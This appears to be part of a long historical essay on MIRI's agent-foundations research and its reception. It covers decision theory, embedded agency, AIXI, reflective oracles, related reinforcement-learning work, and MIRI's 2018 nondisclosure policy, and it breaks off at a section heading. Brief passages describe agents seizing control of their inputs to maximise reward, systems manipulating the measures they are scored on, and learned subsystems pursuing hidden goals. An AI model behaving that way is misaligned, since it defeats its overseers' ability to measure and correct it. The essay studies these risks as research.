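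Many standard learning algorithms estimate the reward from each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues proved that if such a learner settles on a policy and its estimates become accurate, the policy must be "ratifiable", a term from philosophy meaning that every action the policy uses is the best available to an agent who follows it. In Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes is ratifiable, so a learner that keeps trying both options can settle only on taking both, which is the worse policy. A learner that stops exploring early might stay with one box because it never learns that taking both would increase its reward by 5.

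Some learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, Death predicts which of two cities the agent will be in and goes there. Bell and colleagues gave the agent a reward of 10 for avoiding him, so the best policy is to choose each city with equal probability, for an average reward of 5. A common type of learner, which nearly always takes the action it currently rates highest, cannot converge on that policy. They also simulated learners playing rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies the agent's probabilities, with a loss ten times as bad as a win is good. The learners kept switching between moves over longer and longer periods. Bell and colleagues suspected that the switching never stops but could not prove it.

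These results depend on what the predictor can foresee. Bell and colleagues' Death knows the agent's probabilities but not how the coin will land. Yudkowsky and Soares's Death can also predict any random-number generator that runs on a computer, so randomising in that way doesn't help. If Newcomb's predictor forecasts each individual action with fixed accuracy, the problem becomes an ordinary learning task, and the agent can learn from the data that taking one box has the higher average reward. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reported an earlier experiment in which unmodified learning algorithms reached the choice with the highest expected utility in its versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma.

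Bell and colleagues study the same problem as MIRI but do not build on its theory. They took their examples and the idea of ratifiability from academic philosophy, and they do not cite the papers on FDT. The project did have roots in the alignment community. A 2018 AI Safety Camp supported it, and one of its authors, Caspar Oesterheld, also worked with Demski on bounded rationality.

Oesterheld (2019) had already studied an agent that tries to maximise a score from an overseer. The agent uses a decision theory to earn a high score, and the overseer uses one to judge the agent's actions. Oesterheld worked out which of the two describes the agent's behaviour in different situations. Questions about decision theory therefore still arise under Dewey's preferred alternative to HRAD, which relies on human approval, because they also apply to whoever gives the approval.

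*Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes environments that simulate the agent to determine its reward. In one of them, the agent gains a point if it would have acted the same way had all its past rewards been zero, and loses a point otherwise, so it has to learn from its rewards that it should ignore them. This work is close to MIRI's interest in agents that others can simulate, but it tests how well an agent performs in such environments without assuming that FDT is the right way to act.

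Direct use of MIRI's theory is harder to find. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, had FDT compete against causal and evidential decision theory in a simulation of evolution, and reported that it also did well in classical game theory problems. More recent work is less directly linked to MIRI's theory. In infra-Bayesianism, which a MIRI research associate helped introduce in 2020, an agent considers a set of probability distributions and prepares for the worst of them. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) applies this idea to learning agents and discusses Newcomb's problem, arguing that causal and evidential decision theory both misdescribe the causal structure of the agent's environment.

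## Embedded agency and reinforcement-learning research

Reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error, normally treats an agent as something outside the world it acts on. Every real AI system is part of that world, and in 2018 MIRI regrouped most of its theoretical problems around this fact. Several groups of machine-learning researchers have since tried to drop the assumption that the agent is separate. Embedded agency is therefore a good topic for checking whether the field borrowed anything from MIRI or developed similar ideas independently.

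### AIXI, the ideal agent outside its world

In the standard picture, the agent and its environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The agent's program and memory are not part of the environment, so nothing that happens there can change them, and the agent never has to reason about itself. In *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI compare this agent to someone playing a video game, who sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and is clever enough to hold every possible game in his head.

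AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is the ideal version of this agent. It extends Solomonoff's ideal predictor from predicting to acting. AIXI gives every possible history of actions a₁…aₘ, observations o₁…oₘ and rewards r₁…rₘ the weight

w = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)),

where the sum covers every program q that would output those observations and rewards in response to those actions, and ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. At step k, AIXI plans ahead to the last step m and picks the action that leads to the highest weighted total of rₖ + … + rₘ, assuming that it will also choose well later.

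Suppose only two programs fit everything AIXI has seen so far, one 10 bits long and the other 12. AIXI gives the shorter one four times the weight, and so a probability of 80%. Pulling the left lever gives a reward of 1 under both programs, while pulling the right lever gives 0 under the shorter program and 3 under the longer one. With one pull remaining, AIXI pulls the left lever, because the right lever's average reward is only 0.6. With ten pulls remaining, it tries the right lever first. If the reward is 3, AIXI keeps pulling that lever and collects 30 in total, and if the reward is 0, it switches to the left lever and collects 9. The average total is 13.2, compared with 10 for always pulling the left lever.

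Nobody can run AIXI, because no program can work out what every other program would output. But Demski and Garrabrant think it explains how the video-game player works, and they want an equally good explanation of an agent inside the game.

### Where AIXI breaks down

AIXI considers only worlds that a computer could simulate. No computer could simulate AIXI itself, so none of those worlds contains it. Orseau and Ring pointed out in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) that AIXI cannot predict, even in principle, that people will upgrade its code or give it new sensors. They also warned that an agent may take serious risks if it does not realise that something could alter its hardware.

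An agent small enough to build has a different problem. Suppose a robot with a million bits of memory tries to store a complete model of a world that includes the robot. Describing the contents of its own memory could take all million bits, leaving no room for the rest of the world. A compressed model, consisting of the laws of physics and a description of how the world began, might be short enough to store, but the robot would be far too slow to work out everything it implies, so it would again face logical uncertainty.

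A model inside the world can also change what it describes. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping a road that is still under construction, while the builders look at the map and deliberately build the road differently. No map can be accurate in this case, however much paper the mapmaker has.

### The four problems

Demski and Garrabrant divided embedded agency into decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment. They considered these to be four views of one problem.

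Decision theory is harder for an embedded agent because the facts it may be able to work out about the world include its own choice. In the "five-and-ten problem", an agent that wants as much money as possible can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It knows its own program and searches for proofs about what each choice would earn. If it proves that the $5 bill earns more, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10. An agent that searches for long enough takes the $5, even though this procedure looks foolproof.

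The problem comes from the statement P: "If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing." Suppose the agent found a proof of P. It would take the $5 and get $5, so the first half of P would be true. The second half would also be true, because the agent would not have taken the $10, and logicians count any "if" statement with a false condition as true. P is therefore true if it is provable. The agent's axioms are strong enough to prove this, so by Löb's theorem they also prove P. The agent finds that proof and takes the $5.

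The standard way to keep a reinforcement learner from wrongly dismissing an option is to make it act at random now and then. Demski and Garrabrant agreed that this often works, provided the agent can't predict when it will happen, but they described a case where it misleads. An applicant for a job as a security guard faces an interviewer who can read the applicant's program. The interviewer may overlook a theft that would happen only as a rare random act, so the applicant may conclude from its experiments that stealing is profitable. But an applicant that stole as a matter of policy would never get the job. The driverless cars in Bell and colleagues' NeurIPS paper likewise learn the wrong lesson from driving carefully on random days.

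The problem of embedded world-models is how an agent can reason when the truth is too big to be one of its hypotheses. Suppose a coin is fair, but a learner considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 60% of the time or 40% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. Over a long series of tosses, the lead of heads over tails wanders arbitrarily far in both directions, so the learner repeatedly becomes almost certain of one false hypothesis and then of the other.

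Some guarantees hold even when the true world is not among a learner's hypotheses. A Bayesian learner's total prediction loss exceeds that of any hypothesis it considers by at most log(1/p), where p is the probability it initially gave that hypothesis. If p is 1/1,024, the limit is 10 bits, however long the learner runs. But the known guarantees that AIXI will act well, not just predict well, assume that the true world is among its hypotheses.

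Robust delegation covers an agent's trust in a cleverer successor and people's trust in an AI system. It includes Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops tracking what people care about once they optimise for it. A basketball coach who picks players by height alone will get a team that plays less well than the general link between height and ability suggests. In worse cases, extreme optimisation may lead to situations where the measure is unrelated to the goal, or an intelligent system may deliberately manipulate the measure.

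Jessica Taylor, then a MIRI researcher, proposed limiting this damage with a "quantilizer". It starts from a set of actions that people trust on average, ranks them by the measure, and picks at random from the top fraction f. If the measure overestimates the trusted actions by c on average, it overestimates the quantilizer's choice by at most c/f on average, because in the worst case all of the error is in the top fraction. With c = 0.001 and f = 1%, the limit is 0.1. A machine-learning researcher could use this result, but would need another way to choose the trusted set. The design also doesn't ensure that any successors a quantilizer builds will be limited in the same way.

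Subsystem alignment concerns goals that arise inside an agent. Someone who searches a large space of programs for one that performs well may find a program that pursues a goal of its own, much as evolution produced humans, who want many things besides offspring. Testing may not reveal this. For example, a short program that is supposed to print only 1s can do so for an enormous time before it prints a 0, and the longest possible wait grows with program length faster than any computable function. Machine-learning researchers later studied this problem under the name "inner alignment".

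Demski and Garrabrant presented embedded agency as a puzzle worth solving for its own sake, and said little about how the answers would make AI safer. They also argued that such abstract models are for understanding and do not need to run, in answer to programmers who complain that nobody could ever run them. They objected to AIXI because it leaves out problems a real agent has to solve, not because it cannot be run.

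### Is there a theory to find?

Richard Ngo raised the most influential objection a month before MIRI began publishing this material online. According to Issa Rice's wiki page *Something like realism about rationality*, Ngo introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018. He used it for a way of thinking that he found common around MIRI but did not share, in which intelligence resembles momentum more than evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum in one equation and prove things about it. Fitness is essential to biology, but nobody can calculate an animal's fitness from a few basic traits, because it depends on the animal's whole body, genes and surroundings.

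If intelligence is like fitness, there may be no ideal decision theory for MIRI to discover. Ngo's main evidence was that intelligence is messy in people and animals, and in neural networks, the closest thing to intelligence that anyone had built. He was explaining his position more than proving it. He thought mathematics had a good record in general, but expected it to work less well for intelligent thought.

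Demski surprised some readers by replying that he also thought rationality was closer to fitness. He argued that biologists need the theory of evolution even though they cannot write down a fitness function, and that they have built further theories on fitness, such as one explaining why animals help their relatives. He wanted a comparable theory of agents. He did not think the theory had to predict exactly what an AI system would do. Computer-security experts do not predict exactly what attackers will do either, but look for an argument that a system is secure, based on a few very likely assumptions.

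Rohin Shah doubted that this would be enough. He argued that people build complicated things in layers, and that each layer has to be reliable enough for them to forget about the one below. A programmer who writes x + y in Python can assume that the result is the sum. In C she has to remember that a large sum may overflow, and such exceptions soon become unmanageable as layers are added. Physics is precise enough to support many layers, but Shah thought that an imprecise theory could inform only things very close to it, and that MIRI's theories would stay imprecise. He suggested that someone who wants to know how antidepressants work should study animals that take them rather than evolutionary fitness, even if fitness is a fascinating subject.

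In the comments on Issa Rice's post *Plausible cases for HRAD work* (2020), which the two later turned into a paper, David Manheim argued that precision matters because it lets people calculate how wrong a theory will be when they extend it, not because it makes the theory apply more widely. Economists often do better by assuming that consumers are perfectly rational, which they know is false, than by modelling them realistically, because they can roughly estimate the error.

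The alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy thought that a provably aligned but impractical algorithm could guide the design of a practical one, as Q-learning had guided deep Q-learning. Q-learning provably converges on the right answer but is impractical for large problems. Engineers designed deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network, by analogy with it and without any such proof. This is the best precedent that anyone in the debate offered for applying idealised theory to trained networks. The comparison is slightly too favourable to agent foundations, though, because people could run ordinary Q-learning on small problems and see it work before they scaled it up, which nobody could do with most of MIRI's theories.

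Ngo later narrowed his objection. He accepted that there might be a theory of what intelligence is, but doubted that anyone would find it by studying perfect intelligence. He argued that "perfect fitness" makes no sense even to someone who knows evolutionary theory, and that biologists arguably discovered evolution by looking at the organisms around them. Demski partly agreed, but thought Ngo had the direction of MIRI's work backwards. In his view, MIRI had inherited the perfect reasoner from Bayesian decision theory and was trying to make it more realistic. Logical induction, for example, describes how a limited reasoner improves. Demski's description fits logical induction better than MIRI's other work, much of which still assumes unlimited computing power.

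This argument continued in August 2025, when Alex Altair (2025) wrote in *Agent foundations* that he could hardly imagine how experiments would be relevant to his research. An anonymous commenter with a background in mathematics replied that people and language models are both somewhat intelligent and somewhat agent-like, so a theory of agency ought to explain something about them. The commenter quoted Nate Soares's prediction that the first artificial minds would be a "terrible spaghetti-code mess" with no clearly separate goal, and asked how a theory that did not cover such a mess could help.

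Another commenter answered with a list of ideas that came largely from thinking, including Turing machines, information theory and Einstein's work on relativity. The sceptic did not dispute the list, but replied that scientists had used experiments to decide which of their many elegant ideas to keep. I find that hard to answer on Altair's behalf, because agent foundations has had very few ways to discard any of its many ideas. Ngo now says he holds a view very close to the one he criticised in 2018.

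### Orseau and Ring before MIRI's agenda

Laurent Orseau, a researcher in Paris, and Mark Ring, of the Swiss AI institute IDSIA, put the agent inside its world two years before MIRI set out its agenda. They began with two earlier definitions of intelligence. Shane Legg had scored agents by their average reward over all computable environments, which makes AIXI the most intelligent agent possible. However, a real machine built to that design would compute forever and never act. Stuart Russell had instead asked for the best program that a particular computer can run. In both definitions, the computer is outside the environment.

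Orseau and Ring had the environment run the agent. They let πₜ be the agent's entire state at time t, and ρ the probability that the world produces each new state after the earlier ones. A utility function u scores how things are going, and γₜ sets how much time t counts. The value of a history up to time t is then

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)],

with the sum taken over every possible next state πₜ. The best agent is the starting program π₁, of at most a fixed length, that has the highest value. Actions and observations have disappeared from the formula, because they are just ways in which the world changes the agent and the agent changes the world. The designers choose the first program and physics does the rest.

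They illustrated this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules about their neighbours. An agent is a pattern in a small square of the grid, and it scores a point for each moment that a particular part of the pattern, its "heart", stays intact. Moving patterns from elsewhere may destroy the heart, so a good starting pattern has to dodge them or defend itself. After a while there may be no clear line between the agent and the rest of the grid.

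The definition is simple and general, but it does not help the agent much. Demski and Garrabrant objected that it evaluates the agent from the position of a superintelligent designer outside the universe, whereas a real agent has to work out how to think from inside it.

Reinforcement-learning theory influenced MIRI's work on embedded agency. MIRI's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013) covers his work with Ring, including a 2011 result that some ideal agents would seize control of their own inputs to give themselves maximum reward. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014), Fallenstein and Soares built directly on Orseau and Ring's framework, which they called a better fit for the real world than the traditional one. In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares started from Solomonoff's and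 Hutter's theories and asked how to restate them for an agent that is part of the universe and computed by it.

Fallenstein and Soares also described a problem with an agent trusting its future self, which they called the procrastination paradox. Their agent wants a button to be pressed and does not care when. It reasons that if it does nothing now, its future self will either press the button or have proved that the button will get pressed anyway, so it can safely wait. Its future self reasons the same way, and the button never gets pressed. An agent that completely trusts its own future proofs falls into this paradox, while Löb's theorem prevents an agent with ordinary axioms from trusting them at all. Fallenstein and Soares pointed to a partial solution that lets an agent keep rewriting itself indefinitely, but it works only for a restricted class of statements, such as "up to time t,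 the AI does not destroy the world".

### Reflective oracles

MIRI's main technical contribution to this subject concerns the grain-of-truth problem, which is how to get learning players to assign nonzero probability to one another's actual strategies. If a player considers every computable opponent, its own best strategy is generally not computable, so an equally good opponent is not among those it considers. If two players try to simulate each other instead, each has to simulate the other simulating it, and neither finishes.

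In 2015 Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed a solution called a reflective oracle. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no computer can. This one takes a program and a probability p, and answers whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The program may itself consult the oracle. The oracle answers yes if the program's probability of outputting 1 is above p and no if it is below, but it may answer at random if the two are equal.

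That exception removes the paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own chance of outputting 1 is above 50%, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. A definite answer either way would be wrong. If the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, so its chance equals the 50% threshold and a random answer is allowed. A logical inductor treats a similar statement about its own prices in much the same way.

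In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) used these oracles to build the class of strategies that MIRI wished the 2016 reviewers had seen. An ideal Bayesian player who considers every strategy in the class has a best strategy that is also in the class. As Jan Leike wrote in his doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), an agent therefore keeps its grain of truth even when its world contains other agents "of equal power". AIXI cannot keep its grain of truth in such a world.

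The players still need unlimited computing power, and the result does not establish how quickly they learn. But it settled a question game theorists had discussed since 1993. Wyeth and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, extended it to a much wider range of games. "Limit-computable" means that a program can make a series of guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, although nobody can tell when they have settled. Wyeth and colleagues also used the method to construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own future behaviour, which answered an open question from a 2023 paper on self-predicting versions of AIXI.

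### "Three Dogmas" and the big world

Some reinforcement-learning researchers reached similar questions with no visible help from MIRI. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, two of whom worked at Google DeepMind, complained that their field has standard mathematical models of environments but none of agents. They also criticised its habit of treating learning as a search for a final solution, and urged more caution about the idea that maximising a reward can express any goal. They listed embedded agency among the subjects the field's mathematics leaves out, which is very close to MIRI's diagnosis.

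But they credited embedded agency to Orseau and Ring, and their discussion cites none of MIRI's papers. They thanked Mark Ring for conversations that shaped their ideas. Their closest link to MIRI was a citation of Leike's thesis, which they mentioned only as an example of work on very general reinforcement learning. The paper is a call for research and proves nothing new, so it is more useful as evidence of where they found their questions than of progress on them.

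A second line of work begins with the "big world hypothesis", which Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton set out in 2024. Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. The hypothesis is that the world is bigger than the agent, so the agent may never have room to store the best solution and should keep adjusting an approximate one instead. For example, a robot with a small memory might do better to relearn the layout of each building it enters than to settle for one rough map of the whole city. MIRI started from the same premise but worried about what it does to Bayesian reasoning, while Javed and Sutton drew a practical conclusion about learning.

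Researchers usually test such ideas by giving an agent an artificial limit, for instance on its memory. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) disliked this approach because it seems perverse to restrict an agent when so much progress in machine learning has come from making models larger. They put the agent inside the environment, so that it is always smaller than the environment, however much the agent grows. Their environment can run any program, and only neighbouring parts of it affect each other. Their example, like Orseau and Ring's, is the Game of Life.

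They proved that such an agent is in the same position as an ordinary reinforcement learner that sees only part of an infinitely large environment. The proof assumes that the rest of the world can affect the agent's memory only through its inputs. This rules out direct tampering with the memory and mostly restores the usual separation between agent and environment. It is a big concession from MIRI's point of view, because the lack of clean inputs and outputs was the first item on Demski and Garrabrant's list of what makes embedded agents hard to understand.

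Lewandowski and colleagues also proposed a goal, "interactivity", which rewards behaviour that is complex but that the agent can predict from its own experience. An agent scores badly if it repeats one action, which is too simple, or acts at random, which experience does not help to predict. An agent that stops learning does worse than one that continues. In their experiments, ordinary deep networks struggled to sustain interactivity, while deep linear networks did better as they grew. This is surprising because a stack of linear layers can represent only what a single linear layer can, and MIRI's methods had no way to produce a surprise of this kind.

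Unlike Abel and colleagues, they cited *Embedded Agency*, but only to support the remark that researchers usually leave embeddedness out of their problems. The hypothesis, the learning problem and most of the mathematics came from elsewhere. Their paper opens by tracing the study of agents that never stop learning partly to a 1994 thesis by Mark Ring. MIRI built on Ring's later work with Orseau, so the two groups' questions may be similar because they had a common source, rather than because either copied the other or by pure coincidence.

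MIRI may also have had an indirect influence that citations would not show. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025), a response to Abel and colleagues, credits recent interest in alignment and safety with drawing machine learning's attention to questions about agency. It adds that researchers in artificial life, who study lifelike behaviour in computers and other artificial systems, had worked on such questions for decades. MIRI helped create the interest in alignment, so it may deserve some of the credit, but many people who never worked on agent foundations deserve credit too.

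### Google's self-predicting agents

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), a long theoretical paper from Google, is the clearest case of MIRI's mathematics entering machine learning. It tries to explain how several learning agents can deal with one another. Ordinary reinforcement learning repeats what worked in the past, which is risky when the other agents are also changing. The paper proposes agents that predict the whole universe, including their own actions, and cites *Embedded Agency* for the general idea.

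An agent that predicts itself can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose two prisoners serve one year each if both stay silent and two each if both confess. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves three years. If the other prisoner chooses as I do with probability s, I expect to serve 3 − 2s years if I stay silent and 2s if I confess, so silence is better when s is above 75%. At 98%, the figure that Soares and Fallenstein asked about in 2014, I expect about one year if I stay silent and two if I confess.

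This is evidential decision theory, which Meulemans and colleagues openly defend, rather than MIRI's functional decision theory. Evidential decision theory handles partial similarity far more easily because it needs only a probability, not an account of which computations count as the same. It also faces the usual objection from cases like XOR Blackmail.

They proved that such agents expect similar agents to exist. Describing a universe that contains two unrelated agents, each with a 1,000-bit program, takes about 2,000 bits for the agents alone. If both run the same program, it takes little more than 1,000. A predictor that favours short descriptions therefore gives the universe with identical programs far more weight before seeing any evidence. They also proved that their agents reach an approximate equilibrium, in which each acts nearly as well as it can given its beliefs about the universe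 and itself. Those beliefs may be wrong about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, so the result does not guarantee that all the agents cooperate.

All of this requires a grain of truth, which Meulemans and colleagues get from reflective oracles. They called the oracles a "landmark mathematical construction" and cited both the 2015 work and the paper by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein. They also cited earlier work on cooperation between programs that can read each other's code, including a 2019 paper by Andrew Critch, one of the inventors of logical induction. The influence is real, because the second half of their theory would not hold without the oracles or a substitute.

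However, it reached Google through a small circle of researchers. Marcus Hutter, one of the paper's authors, invented AIXI, supervised Leike's doctorate and commented on the grain-of-truth paper before its publication. MIRI's work was most useful to researchers who already shared the institute's interest in ideal agents with unlimited computing power, and they had always been a small minority in machine learning.

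Meulemans and colleagues suggest an answer to Ngo's earlier worry that no such theory would describe trained networks. A language model in a conversation has learned to predict both the text it writes and the text it reads, which are its actions and observations. They think their ideal agents could serve as a theoretical model of such systems. The resemblance is closer than anything MIRI could have pointed to in 2014, when few people expected general-purpose AI to come from text prediction. But developers now usually train the predictor further by rewarding good answers, without using its predictions to plan, and the theorems do not cover that.

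## The unpublished research of 2017 to 2020 and the statement that it failed

Outsiders could judge logical induction, functional decision theory and reflective oracles because MIRI had published them. In 2017 MIRI began a second programme alongside agent foundations and kept most of its results private. In 2020 Nate Soares wrote that the second programme had largely failed, and some people have since misread his statement as a verdict on agent foundations.

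### What MIRI disclosed

Most of what outsiders know about the programme comes from *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, which MIRI (2018) published that November under Soares's name. The ideas came from Soares, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein, who had begun a precursor to the work about three years earlier. MIRI continued to study embedded agency at the same time.

The most ambitious aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent. This method trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to reduce its error. A large network has billions of these numbers, and when training ends nobody knows what most of them do. Soares thought that a powerful AI system built this way would be too opaque to align, even if researchers made it much more robust.

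MIRI wanted a method as broadly applicable as gradient descent that produced systems people could understand and direct, even if it was slower or harder to use. Soares admitted that many ways of attempting this were "shallow, foolish, or otherwise doomed", but he thought MIRI's approach had a chance.

The researchers also looked for parts of thinking that they could make transparent. Early AI programs were fairly transparent because programmers wrote their rules by hand, but hand-written rules never captured much of what people can do. MIRI hoped to gain transparency without going back to such rules or losing touch with the less explicit processing that neural networks do. A third line of work was building software for experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet studied that way. Soares did not say which problems.

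MIRI's staff wrote much of the code in Haskell, a programming language with strong links to mathematics. Every expression in Haskell has a type, such as "number" or "list of numbers", and the compiler rejects a program whose types don't fit together. Type theory, the mathematics behind this, allows types so demanding that writing a program of a certain type amounts to proving a theorem. Soares told potential recruits that they would get clear feedback, such as whether their code type-checked or whether they had a proof. Such feedback catches mistakes in reasoning, but it can't show that the programmer has chosen the right thing to reason about, which reviewers had doubted in 2016.

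MIRI had previously known how to speed up its research only with a rather unusual kind of mathematician. For the new work, it could also use good software engineers, who did not need a doctorate or a background in machine learning. The purpose had not changed, however, and Soares warned that anyone who was not excited by logical inductors or functional decision theory probably would not be excited by the new work either.

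He expected most people outside MIRI to find the work academically interesting but "of no practical interest", and said the new algorithms would not be sorting pictures of cats any time soon. For the moment, the case that MIRI was making progress would rest mostly on abstract arguments. Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, wrote that without the concept of deconfusion she would have considered MIRI's efforts "mostly inane". MIRI had taken up engineering, but it was not trying to produce anything that machine-learning researchers would count as a result.

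### Why MIRI stopped publishing by default

In the same post, Soares announced that MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside the institute unless it decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. Earlier, according to Salamon, MIRI had tried "paranoidly" to make sure that logical induction wasn't dangerous before releasing it.

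One reason for the policy was that a theory of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. Soares explained the uncertainty with two comparisons. One was to interval arithmetic. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds numbers off, and the errors can build up. Interval arithmetic keeps a lower and an upper bound instead, so the square root of a number between 4 and 9 is between 2 and 3. This makes programs more trustworthy but no faster. If MIRI's discoveries were like that, it should publish them as widely as possible.

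Someone can build a program that recognises cats without thinking much about probability, but probability theory was central to how people discovered machine learning. Soares thought MIRI's ideas might play a similar role, and that nobody could tell in advance what an idea would lead to five or ten years later. He therefore favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

Soares added that the danger would be smaller if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, was close. Deep learning would then produce AGI without MIRI's help, and MIRI's theories would matter mainly if they applied to deep-learning systems. MIRI's staff disagreed about how close AGI was, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI was near. Progress since 2018 has come overwhelmingly from neural networks trained by gradient descent.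 By Soares's reasoning, publishing would therefore probably have done less harm than he feared, though nobody outside MIRI knows exactly what MIRI would have published.

MIRI also intended secrecy to help its researchers think. Soares and his colleagues had noticed that they shied away from ideas whose dangers they had not yet considered, and that they thought more freely at closed retreats. Under the new policy, they could share an idea with each other and consider its safety before telling anyone else. The evidence for this benefit was the researchers' own reports. David Manheim, who later co-wrote the paper on arguments for HRAD, recognised the problem from biosecurity, where people avoid discussing some defences in public in case they give attackers ideas.

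Finally, Soares thought that explaining unfinished ideas took a lot of time and did little good. He compared MIRI's research to the laboratory notes of Michael Faraday, who discovered many electromagnetic phenomena but could not describe them mathematically. James Clerk Maxwell later condensed those notes into a few equations, and most scientists could wait for the equations. The comparison also supports sharing unfinished ideas, since Maxwell could write his equations only because he could read Faraday.

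Soares had some reason to be discouraged about explaining himself, because people who had read MIRI's papers often badly misunderstood why it had written them. He complained that AI had no venue where a researcher could report being a little less confused than before, and he apologised that his papers for academic publication poorly explained what he had been confused about. In apologising, he partly conceded the finding of one of the 2016 advisers that *Inductive Coherence* did not explain its relevance to AI risk.

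MIRI expected the policy to have serious drawbacks. The organization would have more trouble recruiting and assessing researchers, getting criticism from outsiders and persuading donors. It would also do less to speed up other people's research, though this did not worry Soares much. He planned to work hard on the recruitment problem and expected MIRI to face most of the other problems in full, but he still thought its research would go significantly faster overall.

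### How people reacted

Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) described MIRI as the first AI group to stop openly publishing all its findings, in a field where researchers routinely post papers online before any review. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, thought it useful for some organisation to take this step, if only because others could see what happened. OpenAI had already written in its charter that it expected to publish less in future for safety and security reasons.

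Machine-learning academics hardly reacted in public. They reacted much more strongly three months later, when OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and withheld the full version because people might misuse it. Researchers argued fiercely about whether this was responsible or a publicity stunt. They wanted to use and study GPT-2, but few of them had been waiting for MIRI's next paper.

Donors continued to give. MIRI opened its annual fundraiser four days after the announcement, and MIRI (2018) reported that 345 donors contributed $946,981, well above the first target of $500,000 but short of the second, $1.2 million. Open Philanthropy made another grant in February 2019 and recommended $7,703,750 more in 2020. In its notes on both grants, it wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before and that a committee's combined judgements had determined the amount. It did not mention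 a new technical review in either note. By the end of 2020 MIRI was comfortable enough to skip its winter fundraiser, so the policy does not seem to have cost it much money.

Some donors were uneasy, however. An annual guide to AI safety charities called the policy "very awkward to deal with". Its author did not want to pressure researchers into publishing something dangerous, but pointed out that a group might also publish nothing because it had produced nothing, or because it enjoyed feeling that it had exciting secrets. A major donor could read the private work and vouch for it to everyone else, but the author knew of no such arrangement at MIRI.

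Alignment researchers discussed the policy on LessWrong under Rob Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), which linked to Soares's post. Ben Pace, who helped run the site, thought the policy made sense for a group that wanted to concentrate on research but was a very bad way to build a field. Alex Turner, who was planning a dissertation on AI systems with limited impact, worried that he would spend years rediscovering things MIRI already knew. Donald Hobson was thinking of students who might join MIRI in five years and would normally prepare by reading its current work. He suggested that MIRI post rough notes once it was confident they were safe, because dedicated readers would cope with the mess.

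A few people tried to engage with the research itself. Charlie Steiner wondered what could replace neural networks and gradient descent, since any model that recognises cats or evaluates Go positions will be complicated. He guessed that MIRI might build such a model from pieces small enough for a person to understand, with few connections between them. John Maxwell thought MIRI was confusing itself by using "optimisation" for two things. In machine learning it normally means finding the highest or lowest value of a function, but MIRI also used it for an agent changing the world to suit its preferences. He doubted the two had much in common. This was a reasonable criticism of the post, but he could not check whether the same confusion affected the research.

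Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student in AI at Berkeley, came closest to giving a machine-learning researcher's assessment. He wrote in his newsletter on alignment research that MIRI had not given enough detail for him to say anything useful about the technical work. He supported deconfusion in general but thought that MIRI underestimated either its difficulty or the chance that existing concepts were good enough, and probably both. He found the secrecy reasonable if one accepted MIRI's other views.

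### Judging work that nobody could read

No one outside the institute could honestly have given a different answer from Shah's. In 2016 an anonymous reviewer found gaps in the proof of a lemma, and Jessica Taylor published clarifications. Outsiders could not check the new research in this way. Soares wrote in his 2018 post that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the "tiling agents" problem, which is how an agent can approve a successor that reasons as it does, but there was no proof to read, so outsiders had to take his word for it. He promised a paper "soon", then added "Or, at least, eventually".

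Buck Shlegeris, who worked on the private research, answered questions online in November 2019. He described his technical work as thinking about various kinds of mathematics and writing related programs, and said there would be many questions he could not answer. That description was too general for anyone to replicate an experiment or test a program from it.

People's opinions of the research therefore depended on how much they trusted MIRI. Someone impressed by logical induction could reasonably expect more good work from the same people, while someone unimpressed had no reason to reconsider. The silence of machine-learning academics between 2018 and 2020 is not evidence that the work was bad, because they hadn't seen it. They may well have disliked it if they had, as Soares himself expected.

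### What Soares wrote in 2020

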